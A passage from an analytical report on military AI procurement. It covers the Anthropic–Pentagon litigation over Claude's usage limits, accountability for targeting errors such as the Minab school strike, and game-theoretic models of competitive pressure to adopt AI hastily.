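| Law behind the designation | A defence procurement statute | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic on nearly all claims | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon by two votes to one |
| Main finding | The government unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism | The Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a security risk in the continued use of Claude |

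In California, Judge Rita Lin wrote that the government had backed away from its main claim, that Anthropic could access Claude after delivery. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and its remaining argument was that it could not trust the company. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the final order permanently blocks the measures Anthropic challenged in that case but leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

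In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas held that weighing the risks of a new technology was part of the defence secretary's job. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that his court had refused in April to suspend the designation, partly because it did not want judges to manage how the department obtained vital AI during a war. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree.

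For now, the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under the 2018 act stands, while the California order blocks the wider penalties, such as the ban on defence contractors doing unrelated business with Anthropic. The judges disagree about whether the company was a security risk, but their disagreement does not cast doubt on a defence ministry's right to reject a product because it dislikes the supplier's terms.

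The California record also shows that Anthropic could not enforce its limits on the military version of Claude or directly see how the Pentagon used it. The software scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not see the scores. This arrangement protects a buyer because the supplier can't switch off or alter the model in the middle of a war, but the supplier has to trust the buyer to respect the limits. A contract could reduce the need for that trust by letting an inspector with a security clearance confirm each year that the ministry has kept to the limits, without telling the supplier about any operation.

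### Who should set the limits

The main argument for leaving limits on use to elected governments is accountability. Voters can remove a government that fights recklessly, but they can't remove a supplier's chief executive, who may live in another country. Limits set by suppliers could also be impractical, because a force with ten AI suppliers could face ten usage policies, and an officer planning an urgent strike can't consult ten legal departments. If a supplier could withdraw a product whenever it objected to a use, commanders would be unwise to rely on it.

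This argument is weaker when the government has set few limits of its own. An "any lawful use" term prohibits only what the law prohibits, and there is little law on decision support. It is disputed whether Article 36 applies, the American directive excludes such software, and the UN talks are about something else. Amodei made a similar argument about surveillance, that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. A defender of the Pentagon could fairly answer that legislatures should replace outdated laws, rather than companies making up for them in their terms of service.

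Suppliers have a good argument for setting limits on how a model is used, because they have usually tested it more than anyone else and may know of failures that a customer has not yet met. Aircraft manufacturers similarly state a maximum load, and air forces do not regard that as a veto over their operations. A company is also free not to sell, and a government that dislikes its terms can buy from someone else.

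But engineering knowledge supports only some refusals. A supplier that says its model misidentifies people too often to choose targets alone is describing its own product, and a ministry can ask for the test results. A supplier has no special expertise in the moral judgement that a use would be wrong however well the model worked, though it may still refuse to take part. Its refusal also protects few people if a competitor sells the same capability without conditions, as Hegseth said others would.

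The timing and form of a limit probably matter more than who proposes it. When a supplier states fixed limits before the sale and the ministry signs, an elected government has accepted them and can plan around them. A ministry should refuse a clause that lets the supplier decide limits case by case during a war. It should also expect trouble if it signs a contract with limits, organizes its headquarters around the product, and then demands that the supplier remove them within three days.

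If a supplier refuses to support a use because its model did badly in its own safety tests, that refusal is also evidence about the product. A ministry gains nothing by switching to a vendor that will agree to the use unless that vendor's model does better in the same tests.

Both sides need limits they can measure. The term "lethal autonomous warfare" clearly covers a drone that picks its own targets, but it may not cover a headquarters where software nominates a thousand targets a day and ten officers approve them all. A contract could settle this by setting a minimum review time for each target, or a minimum share of planted errors that reviewers must catch. Both the ministry and an inspector could check those figures in the logs.

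## Deciding who answers for errors

A contract can limit what a targeting system does, but someone still has to answer when a strike kills the wrong people. Several people and organisations will usually have contributed to the mistake, and each may be able to point to another. They can answer for it in five ways:

- *Criminal:* a court punishes a person.
- *Disciplinary:* the force or agency reprimands, demotes or dismisses someone.
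- *Civil:* the injured or bereaved sue for money.
- *Political:* a minister explains the strike to parliament and may lose office.
- *Repair:* a state that has broken international law makes good the harm.

A ministry that thinks only of criminal trials will find that almost nobody answers for anything.

### Eight contributors to one false target

Suppose an enemy stored rockets in a warehouse until two years ago. A food distributor now uses the building, but the intelligence record still lists it as a rocket store. The software detects lorries loading there at night and ranks the building high as a target. A reviewer passes it, a commander approves it, and the strike kills nine workers.

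| Contributor | What they could know | What they controlled | How they might answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data owner | The newest image was three years old | Whether to recheck the record or mark it as expired | Disciplinary |
| Developer | The software treats night-time loading as suspicious | Training data and on-screen warnings | Civil, or under the contract |
| Tester | The trial used only fresh records | The choice of test cases | Disciplinary |
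| Buyer | The gaps in the trial and the shortage of reviewers | Whether to buy, and on what conditions | Political or disciplinary |
| Analyst | Whatever the screen and six minutes allowed | Whether to pass the nomination | Disciplinary, or criminal if the analyst knew the truth |
| Legal adviser | The description in the target folder | The advice, and whether to ask how old the image was | Disciplinary |
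| Commander | The folder, the advice and the pace of work | Approval, review time and rules for rechecking | Criminal, disciplinary or political |
| State | Everything its agencies knew between them | Money, staff and rules | Repair |

The data owner and the buyer could most easily have prevented this error, and they made their decisions long before the strike. The analyst and the lawyer were much closer to the strike but had little chance of noticing the error. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a March 2026 legal analysis of the Minab strike, US doctrine places a military lawyer at each level of the targeting process, but a legal review that starts from an outdated classification would not have exposed the mistake. It also holds that targeting officers, lawyers and the approving commander all share the duty to verify a target, even when an intelligence agency supplied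 the data.

Civil claims against developers face a large obstacle, at least in the United States. Relatives of people who died on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the government and companies that built the Aegis system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the case, largely because American law bars claims that arise from combat. A ministry therefore can't count on lawsuits to make suppliers careful.

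### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers argue that when a learning machine causes harm, there may be nobody to hold responsible. Andreas Matthias made the general argument in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). It has roughly three steps:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they could foresee its behaviour and control it.
2. A machine that learns can behave in ways that neither its makers nor its users could foresee or control.
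3. Nobody is therefore responsible for some of what such a machine does.

Robert Sparrow applied the idea to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007) and added the premise that killing in war is permissible only if someone is responsible for the deaths. He argues that the programmers are not responsible if they warned the buyer that the weapon might choose wrongly, and that the commander is not responsible for choices the weapon made by itself. The machine can't be responsible either, because nobody can meaningfully punish it. Sparrow concludes that using such a weapon would be wrong.

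Matthias's first premise still seems right when a human approves each strike. The second is partly right, since an officer often can't tell why the software gave the warehouse a high score. But the officer only has to judge whether the building is a rocket store, which a recent photograph could settle, and doesn't have to predict the software. The conclusion no longer follows, because the officer could have found out the truth and refused the strike.

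This reply depends on the quality of the human review. An officer who reviews a nomination in 20 seconds from a one-line summary knows and controls little more than the commander in Sparrow's argument. But someone decided that 20 seconds was enough, knowing how many nominations were arriving and how many reviewers were on shift. In most cases, responsibility has moved up the chain of command rather than disappeared.

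Sparrow's argument is also open to doubt for a fully autonomous weapon. A commander who knows that a weapon picks the wrong target one time in fifty, and uses it anyway, is responsible for taking that risk. It doesn't seem to matter that nobody could have predicted which choice would be wrong.

A gap in responsibility remains when everyone has acted reasonably. If the rockets left the warehouse last night, after a careful check, there may be nobody to blame for the nine deaths. That could happen with paper maps too, but AI probably makes it more common because it divides the work among more people who each see less of the whole.

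### The commander and the moral crumple zone

Armed forces usually hold that the commander always remains responsible. This rule has considerable merit. Officers accept responsibility along with the powers of command, and a commander who expects to answer for every strike has a reason to insist on good data and enough reviewers. The rule also stops anyone from blaming the software.

"Responsible" can mean answerable or to blame. A commander can have a duty to explain everything a unit does, and to correct its errors, without being to blame for all of it. If an officer took over the headquarters last week and had no way of learning that analysts' corrections never reached the database, that officer should answer questions about the strike, but punishment would be unfair.

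Madeleine Clare Elish raises a related objection in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator similarly protects an automated system and its makers by absorbing the blame when the system fails, despite having had little control over it. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot had disconnected. The pilots then made serious mistakes, but years of reliable automation had given them very little practice at flying by hand at that height.

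In a targeting headquarters, the junior reviewer whose name appears beside the approval is most at risk of being blamed for an error. Some reviewers will deserve the blame, such as one who sees sacks of flour in a clear photograph and still approves a strike on the warehouse. An inquiry should ask whether the reviewer, given the time and evidence available, could have decided differently without being penalised for it. If not, it should examine the decisions of whoever set the review time.

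### Why honest mistakes are rarely war crimes

Not every violation of the law of armed conflict is a war crime, as Rona points out in *The Iranian School Strike* (2026). A war crime also requires a guilty state of mind (the mental element). The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge. Its most relevant offence for a strike on a school is "intentionally directing attacks against civilian objects". According to the March Just Security analysis, even gross negligence would not be enough.

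The number of deaths does not determine whether an attack was a war crime either, because war crimes concerned with attack decisions are almost always defined by conduct rather than result (Corn, 2024, *The Conduct of Hostilities, Attack Effects, and Criminal Accountability*). An officer who deliberately fires at a school may have committed a war crime even if the shot misses, but killing 150 people by honest mistake may not be one.

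Courts judge an attack by what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time. The classic case is Lothar Rendulic, a German general who devastated northern Norway in 1944 because he expected a Soviet advance that never came. An American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge because he had honestly believed the danger was real. Under the modern test, commanders must also make reasonable use of the information they can get.

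Targeting software could make it easier or harder to hold a commander responsible under this standard. If the screen shows that the newest image is seven years old, a commander can hardly claim not to have known. But a high confidence score can make a poorly founded belief look reasonable.

The main dispute is over recklessness. An officer who notices a serious risk of hitting the wrong target and goes ahead is reckless, while one who fails to notice the risk is negligent. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, who had commanded Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo, and held that recklessness could meet the state-of-mind requirement for the crime of attacking civilians. Cox (2021), in *Recklessness, Intent, and War Crimes*, criticises the claim that such rulings make recklessness sufficient in general. Cox disputes the usual account of how far tribunals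 can shape customary law, which comes from what states do and accept as law.

The American attack on a hospital in Kunduz in 2015 killed 42 people. Central Command released its investigation in April 2016 and concluded that no war crime had occurred, because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. Sixteen service members received administrative punishments and none stood trial. *Mistakes in War* records that commentators widely criticised the decision. Part of the debate was over recklessness.

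Whether recklessness is enough for criminal liability matters a great deal for AI, because testing gives a commander a known error rate. Suppose a commander knows that one in ten of a system's target nominations is false and approves them all without further checks. That might be criminal if recklessness is enough, but it probably isn't if the law requires intent, since the commander expects each target to be real. No treaty sets a maximum error rate. Because liability may depend on knowing the rate, a ministry could protect its officers by not measuring it, which is another reason to make testing compulsory.

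Prosecutors can also use the doctrine of command responsibility, under which commanders answer for crimes by their subordinates that they failed to prevent or punish. The March analysis describes the Rome Statute as requiring that the commander knew of the violation or consciously disregarded clear information about it. That second test is the Statute's rule for civilian superiors, while the wording for military commanders is "should have known". Even under this lower threshold, a subordinate must have committed a crime, so the doctrine does not apply if the analyst made an honest mistake.

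### The legal assessment of Minab

There is a strong case that the United States broke the law of armed conflict when it attacked the Minab school. The March analysis finds two separate violations. First, the school was not a military objective, so attacking it breached the duty of distinction on its face. The United States accepts a good-faith belief as a defence, but only if the belief is reasonable. The second violation concerns precautions. The school was a fixed site, and unclassified satellite images showed its civilian use, so it is very hard to argue that planners did everything feasible to verify the target. Human Rights Watch's *US School Attack Findings Show Need for Reform, Accountability* (2026) quotes its Washington director, Sarah Yager, as saying that the violation "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake".

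After the first missile hit, the head teacher reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room, which the second missile struck. It is not publicly known whether anyone reassessed the target between missiles, or whether the missiles were already on a fixed programme. If officers knew what the first had hit, the legal position would be far more serious.

Whether anyone committed a war crime is much less clear. According to the March analysis, a mistake based on old database entries "falls well short" of intent, and there is little prospect of a prosecution under the federal war crimes statute, which excludes collateral damage and lawful attacks. The analysis suggests dereliction of duty instead, an offence under Article 92 of the US military's criminal code. A prosecutor would have to show that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and neglected it, but not that the person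 meant to hit a school. However, Article 92 applies only to people in uniform, so it would not cover a civilian analyst or a contractor, and someone would still have to connect the failure to a particular person.

The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* agrees that a failure to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, but treats a gross failure as possible evidence of intent or recklessness. It argues that the failure at Minab was so apparent that it would be hard to deny that those responsible had at least accepted the risk. This seems too strong as a claim about everyone involved, since the people who developed the target reportedly never learned it was a school.

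The case for liability is stronger against whoever bypassed the software's warnings about old information. According to the March analysis, command responsibility was unlikely without evidence that commanders had received a specific warning, and CNN reported the bypassed alerts four months later. Those alerts apparently concerned outdated data in general, and nobody has said publicly whether one was attached to this building. Still, going ahead after such a warning to save time is close to recklessness. In April, Lawfare had already published an argument that sufficiently reckless individuals might be guilty of a war crime, and that the inquiry should also examine Hegseth's cuts to civilian-harm staff.

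In September the UN's independent fact-finding mission on Iran went further, finding "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. According to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile aimed at the base. Rona, in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (2026), explains that the finding rests on a reckless failure to verify the target. The White House called the Human Rights Council, which set up the mission, a source of "unserious nonsense", and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility.

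There are better reasons for caution than those. "Reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than a criminal court would apply. The mission itself noted that the United States had neither answered its requests for information nor fully disclosed its own inquiry. The label "indiscriminate" is also awkward, because an indiscriminate attack is normally one that is not aimed at a specific military objective, and these missiles were aimed precisely at a building that someone had taken for one. Rona thinks the mission could have said more to make its case. *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (Opinio Juris, 2026) makes a stronger objection. It is not defending Washington, since it calls the war on Iran an act of aggression and has no doubt that the United States committed war crimes during it.

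In November, *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) examined whether the strike violated humanitarian law, and left American accountability to a second article, *The United States' Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II*. It makes sense to separate the two questions because, on the public evidence, a violation is very likely, while a war crime is possible but unproven. The unpublished military inquiry probably records who saw which warning and when, which would decide whether the strike was a war crime.

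### How a state can be responsible when nobody is guilty

International law holds a state responsible when the conduct was the state's own and broke one of its obligations. The acts of soldiers on duty count as the state's. For most obligations, including the duty to verify targets, the state's responsibility does not depend on first finding an individual guilty. The Hague Convention of 1907, which binds the United States, makes a state responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and liable to pay compensation when they violate the rules of land warfare.

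In the Minab case, the analyst's 2019 note about the building apparently never reached the people with the authority to take it off the target list. No individual had both the knowledge and the authority, but the United States as a whole did. A state can therefore fail to do everything feasible even if each of its officials has a reasonable excuse.

Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) argues that the duty to verify targets includes making sure the AI system is accurate and reliable. If that is right, a ministry that skips the system's trials may contribute to a legal violation when forces use it in a strike years later.

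Responsibility for errors is hard to enforce internationally. Neither the United States nor Iran is a member of the International Criminal Court, which tries only individuals. The International Court of Justice hears disputes between states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction, and the UN mission's findings are not binding. The mission called for full compensation and independent investigation, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026), but nobody can compel either.

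States sometimes discipline officials and compensate victims without a trial. After the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six. The United States paid $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead, and $28 million for the damage to the embassy. But those victims had the backing of a powerful government. A ministry that wants all victims to have a chance of redress has to arrange this when it has no particular strike to defend.

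### Requirements to settle before purchase

The first requirement is a named officer who answers for the whole system, including the data, the tests and the number of reviewers. British policy already requires something like this. The officer needs the power to suspend the system and a budget for fixing it. Otherwise, the post will only shift blame to a more senior person who can't prevent the errors. Officers often change jobs every two or three years, so each successor should sign for a written list of known faults. The salaries cost little. The main drawback is that the officer may suspend a tool on a day when commanders want to use it.

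The contract should already provide for the logs, and any credible report of civilian deaths should automatically block their deletion. If the log of each nomination takes 50 megabytes, images included, 1,000 nominations a day produce about 18 terabytes a year, which fits on one large hard disk. Protecting and searching secret records will cost far more than storing them. Officers may dislike a system that documents their mistakes, though the same log could clear a reviewer by showing that the screen displayed no date for the image.

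The third requirement is an investigator from outside the command that carried out the strike. The investigator should report to the minister or an inspector-general, with a copy to a parliamentary committee, so that the command cannot keep the findings to itself, as Central Command did after Minab. In the Minab case, the March analysis goes further and argues that an investigation by the responsible party alone is not enough when so many civilians have died. UN special rapporteurs also raised the duty to investigate in a July letter to Washington, published by the UN human rights office (OHCHR, 2026). A ministry could appoint a judge or a foreign expert for the worst cases.

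If each investigator cost, for illustration, $150,000 a year, a permanent team of ten would cost $1.5 million a year. A less obvious drawback is that witnesses who fear prosecution say very little. The US Air Force deals with this after crashes by running two inquiries. A safety investigation keeps witness statements confidential so that people will talk, and a separate accident investigation produces a public report. A targeting force could do the same, provided that criminal investigators can gather their own evidence from the logs.

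Armed forces resist the publication requirement most. They object that a report may reveal how good their satellites are, expose staff to reprisals, or teach an enemy how to fool the software. These are serious reasons to withhold some details, such as the cut-off score or an analyst's name, but weak reasons to withhold how old the newest image was, whether anyone had bypassed a warning, or whether the software had nominated the building. Central Command published a redacted version of the Kunduz investigation, so partial disclosure is possible. Security concerns also seem unlikely to explain the Pentagon's reported plan to hold back the Minab findings until after an election.

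A workable rule might require a statement of the basic facts within 60 days and a redacted report within a year. Someone outside the command, such as a judge with a security clearance, should decide on the redactions. *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict* (Trumbull, 2026) argues that this body of law is badly suited to giving the public immediate clarity, so the facts should not have to wait for a legal verdict. Publication takes staff time and causes embarrassment, and it may strengthen claims against the state, but it also lets allies who use the same software look for the same fault.

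Finally, the ministry needs a budget for compensation, which belongs in the system's estimated price. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the families of Iranians killed on Flight 655 $300,000 for each victim who had earned a wage and $150,000 for each who had not, without accepting legal liability. At those rates, without adjusting for inflation, compensation for the 157 people Airwars has named at Minab would total about $29 million if all the adults had been earning. In the earlier example where the better software still led to 57 civilian deaths, compensation would be between $8.6 million and $17.1 million.

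The ministry should pay when a strike harms civilians by mistake, even if nobody was at fault. If payment depended on finding fault, the ministry would save money by delaying its inquiry. Getting money to families in an enemy country is difficult, and some claims will be false. A neutral state or a humanitarian organisation could check the claims and pass on the payments, for a fee. The ministry should make this arrangement with the intermediary before a war, when neither side yet has a reason to refuse.

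## Weighing the pressure from competitors

Tests, reviewers, contract terms and independent investigators all take time, and a rival may decide to do without them. A ministry that insists on them will hear, probably from its own generals, that the rival will field military AI first.

### The case for haste

Suppose two armies have similar weapons, but one needs ten minutes to find and hit a launcher and the other needs forty. The slower army keeps firing at places the enemy has already left and loses its own launchers before it can use them. The Strategist's *AI in theatre* (2025) claims that the side that can decide and act "fastest, and with confidence, wins the initiative".

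If the slower army loses the war, its careful procedures won't protect anyone in the territory it gives up, and the victor may treat civilians there far worse. Waiting also puts an army at a disadvantage if war breaks out during the extra year of testing. The rival will build its software whether or not the other side waits. On this view, restraint by one side alone makes that side less secure and protects nobody.

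On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth made it official American policy to adopt military AI quickly. In its AI strategy memorandum, the Department of War (2026) calls military AI a race "for the foreseeable future" and tells its leaders that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memorandum doesn't estimate either risk or define alignment, which in AI research usually means how closely a system's behaviour matches what people intend.

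Under Hegseth's orders, officials must weigh risks "as if we were at war" and remove "blockers" in areas that include testing and certification. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth also ordered measurements of deployment speed, usage and "mission impact", but did not require a count of false targets.

The case for haste is strong when speed would decide a war. The claim that one-sided restraint protects nobody is much weaker for targeting software than for a dangerous virus. A laboratory accident in one country could kill people everywhere, so another country's caution is only a partial defence. But people killed because of a false target die in a strike by the state that used the software, so that state's own caution can prevent some of those deaths. In the earlier example with 95 false nominations, reviewers who caught 80% of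 them instead of 30% would prevent about 48 more wrongful strikes, however reckless the enemy was.

### What rivals and allies have in service

The evidence on China is detailed, but it mostly shows what the armed forces want. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024. The requests included software to support targeting, a system to control more than 80 aircraft or drones at once, and many tools to detect American ships and submarines. Most budgets were small and many deadlines were only three to six months away, so the PLA was probably experimenting. The researchers say they cannot tell which requests led to working systems that were adopted.

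Contracts are slightly better evidence than requests. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* found that state-owned companies still lead in AI-related defence contracts, but newer suppliers and research institutions also play a substantial part. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* says that Chinese officers and soldiers already use AI to simulate battlefields and model enemy behaviour, which sounds more like training and planning than live targeting.

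For Russia, the clearest public evidence on decision support is again a statement of aims. Probasco and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on decision support, quote a Russian text that describes the goal of "completely eliminating the influence of the human factor" in political and military decisions, which no system could do. Ukrainian military intelligence reported in 2025 that Russia's V2U attack drone could search for and select targets by itself, but an autonomous weapon reveals little about the software in Russian headquarters. Russia may still have decision-support software there, since armies have good reasons to hide what works.

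More is known about the United States and its partners. Maven is in service throughout the US commands. NATO bought a version in 2025, about six months after setting out its requirement, and by July 2026 was using it to track Russian forces and plan operations, according to 24 Канал's *НАТО розгорнуло систему штучного інтелекту Palantir для відстеження військ Росії*, which cites a report in The Times. Ukraine's Delta is also in service. Poland is at an earlier stage. It had signed a contract for Maven by the end of November 2026, according to Adamowski (2026), *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*. Japan has only set a target of speeding up decisions with AI by 2027.

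Judging by public evidence, the armies ahead in this kind of software are mostly those of the United States and its allies. For many defence ministries, the pressure to buy probably comes at least as much from allies as from enemies, because a headquarters that can't exchange target data with its allies is a burden to them.

That pressure is a reason to agree on common rules. In *AI on the Frontline*, Kreps (2025) notes that NATO members already apply different confidence thresholds to their systems. She imagines two allied teams that receive the same intelligence. One fires on the software's recommendation while the other waits for a human review, so they miss the chance to strike together and waste aircraft fuel. The allies could fix this by agreeing that both teams will wait for review, or that both will fire on the recommendation.

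### A game with two states

Game theory can show when the argument from rivals works. Suppose states A and B each choose whether to adopt military AI carefully or hastily. In the table, A's payoff comes first and higher numbers are better.

| | B is careful | B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A is hasty** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 4 by being hasty and 3 by being careful. If B is hasty, A gets 2 by being hasty and 1 by being careful. Haste is therefore A's best choice either way, and B's too by the same reasoning. In this prisoner's dilemma, both end up with 2, although they could each have had 3 if both were careful.

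Now subtract an accident cost of 2 from any state that is hasty.

| | B is careful | B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **A is hasty** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Care is now the best choice for each state whatever the other does, so neither has to trust the other. Any expected loss from haste above 1 point would be enough, not just a loss of 2, because haste was worth one extra point in the first table. For example, a 10% chance of an accident that would take away 20 points is an expected loss of 2.

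The main question is whether the hasty state bears the losses from its own accidents. It certainly does when its software selects its own troops as targets, or when it loses the use of an ally's bases after a terrible strike. But if the dead are foreign civilians and nobody publishes the inquiry, other people bear most of the loss, and the government may behave as if the loss were half a point. Automatic compensation and compulsory publication of inquiries make the state bear more of it. A parliament can therefore change the payoffs without any agreement with the rival.

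States also make this choice repeatedly, with every purchase and update. Suppose again that the accident cost is zero, and that each state stays careful until it sees the other being hasty, then is hasty in every later round. A state that switches to haste gains one point this round and loses one in every later round. Staying careful is worthwhile if the state values each round at least half as much as the one before it. The weakness of this strategy is that each state must be able to see the other's haste, and software is very easy to hide.

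In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) analyse a game in which two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. If the expected harm from losing control is high enough, pausing is in each state's interest. At some lower levels of expected harm, the states are in what the researchers call a "Trust" world, where both prefer a shared pause to a shared race, but each fears being the only one to pause.

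The simple game becomes a trust problem if the payoff for being hasty against a careful rival drops from 4 to 2.5, with no penalty for accidents. Each state then does best by matching its rival, whether the rival is careful or hasty. The payoff might drop this way if the careful state can catch up quickly. However, Roussel and colleagues are concerned with uncontrolled superintelligence, which would be ruinous for everyone, so the harms they consider are on a different scale from those of targeting errors.

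### "Racing to the precipice"

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins everything.

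The winner's AI works with probability s. If it works, the winner gets 1 and each losing team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. If it fails, there is a disaster and everyone gets 0. When e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for a losing team as a disaster.

When nobody knows anyone's capability, each of n teams chooses

s = µ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1.

Safety therefore falls with more teams or more enmity. It is higher when µ is high, because teams then differ so much in skill that cutting corners rarely changes who wins. The next table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from the model's formulas, when µ is 2 and enmity is at its maximum.

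| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

These percentages follow from the assumptions and aren't forecasts. Halving the enmity cuts the 42% to 23%. Surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when competitors know where they stand, because a leader who can see a rival close behind gives up safety to stay in front. A leader with a big margin can be careful.

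Several of these assumptions fit a ministry buying targeting software badly. A state that buys second can have much the same product next year, sometimes from the same supplier, so there is no single prize for buying first. Safety also doesn't always reduce performance. Connecting analysts' corrections to the target database makes strikes both safer and more useful, because it helps missiles hit the naval base rather than the school next door.

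The model is too optimistic about military buyers in one respect. It assumes that a disaster would hurt the reckless team as much as everyone else, which gives every team some reason for caution. A state whose errors kill mainly foreigners has less reason for caution, so it might be less careful than the model predicts. The temptation to cut corners when a hostile rival is close still seems to apply to military buyers.

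*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adapts the model to states competing over a military technology. It drops the assumption that the top performer always wins and adds "decisiveness", a measure of how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. Less decisive races are usually safer.

Decisiveness also determines whether a race becomes more dangerous when states know each other's capabilities as well as their own. In the main illustration, this knowledge makes the race riskier if decisiveness is above 6 and safer if it is below. At 6, a lead of 0.1 in performance raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 65%. A six-month lead in headquarters software is probably much less decisive than that. If so, openness between rivals would tend to reduce the danger here, contrary to what the original model suggests.

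Timing may matter for agreements too. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two AI companies whose capabilities can advance faster than safety. Evenly matched rivals both pause when only slightly past the safe level, but race once far beyond it. The model covers companies, not armies, but it gives some reason to negotiate limits early.

### Whether an early lead lasts

The case for haste depends on the first army to adopt keeping its advantage. According to Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, set out in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), how an innovation spreads depends on its financial cost and on how much a force has to change its organisation to use it. Cheap innovations that fit existing habits spread fast, so the first user's lead is short. Those that require new careers, training and ideas spread slowly, and the forces that manage the change can stay ahead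 for a long time.

Having the equipment first does not guarantee a lasting lead. Britain had the first aircraft carrier with a full-length flight deck, in 1918, but the American and Japanese navies reorganised more extensively around carriers and led in carrier warfare by the Second World War.

Targeting software is fairly cheap by military standards, partly because commercial customers pay for much of the underlying AI, and suppliers will sell it to many countries. Adoption-capacity theory would therefore predict that the software alone gives only a short lead. Organising an army to use it is much harder. The XVIII Airborne Corps spent about two years on exercises before its system became central to targeting. A rival that buys similar software can't match an army's connected databases and trained reviewers within a month.

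The best argument for acquiring military AI quickly is that forces learn by using a system, so a late start delays that learning. This supports early trials more than early unrestricted use, because a corps can practise every step of using the system at a firing range.

Testing accounts for little of the delay. In the earlier contract example, repeating the officers' trial took two weeks, while the corps took two years to reorganise its work.

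Other analysts also distinguish having the technology from benefiting from it. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five AI races between the United States and China, and treat inventing AI and bringing it into security organisations as separate races. Andrew Lohn argues in a September 2026 report for CSET that winning the AI race does not guarantee a military benefit without a "theory of victory", an account of how the capability would lead to the result a country wants. A ministry could reasonably demand such an account from anyone who says it is falling behind.

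### The missile gap

Governments can also be badly wrong about how far ahead a rival is. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that the US Air Force privately estimated the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. The United States hurried to close this "missile gap". By 1961, when it learned of its mistake, it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The United States kept building them anyway, and had produced more than 1,000 by 1965.

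Khrushchev's boast about Soviet missiles hurt both sides. He had hoped the Americans would give up the race, but they built far more missiles than he could match at the time. Secrecy about military AI could have a similar effect. Garcia argues in *AI in military decision-making* that states that can't assess each other's capabilities tend to assume the worst.

Governments can also underestimate a rival, as American officials did with the Soviet satellite programme until Sputnik went into orbit in October 1957. The missile gap is therefore a reason to check estimates of a rival rather than lower them all.

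A briefing that presented China's 9,000 requests as 9,000 capabilities could easily exaggerate the threat, as claims of a missile gap did during the Cold War. Chinese specialists seem less confident than such a briefing would suggest. Sam Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), which reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles, found that defence experts worried about poor data, vulnerable networks and inadequate testing. Both these experts and the Western officials who warn about China may be arguing for bigger budgets.

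A ministry can guard against exaggeration by asking its intelligence service to grade each claim about a rival's system by whether the system has been requested, is under contract, is on trial, or has been seen in use. The service should also say what the system lets the rival do that it could not do before. If most of the claims are about systems that have only been requested or are under contract, the ministry usually has time for a proper trial.

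### Faster decisions, wars and escalation

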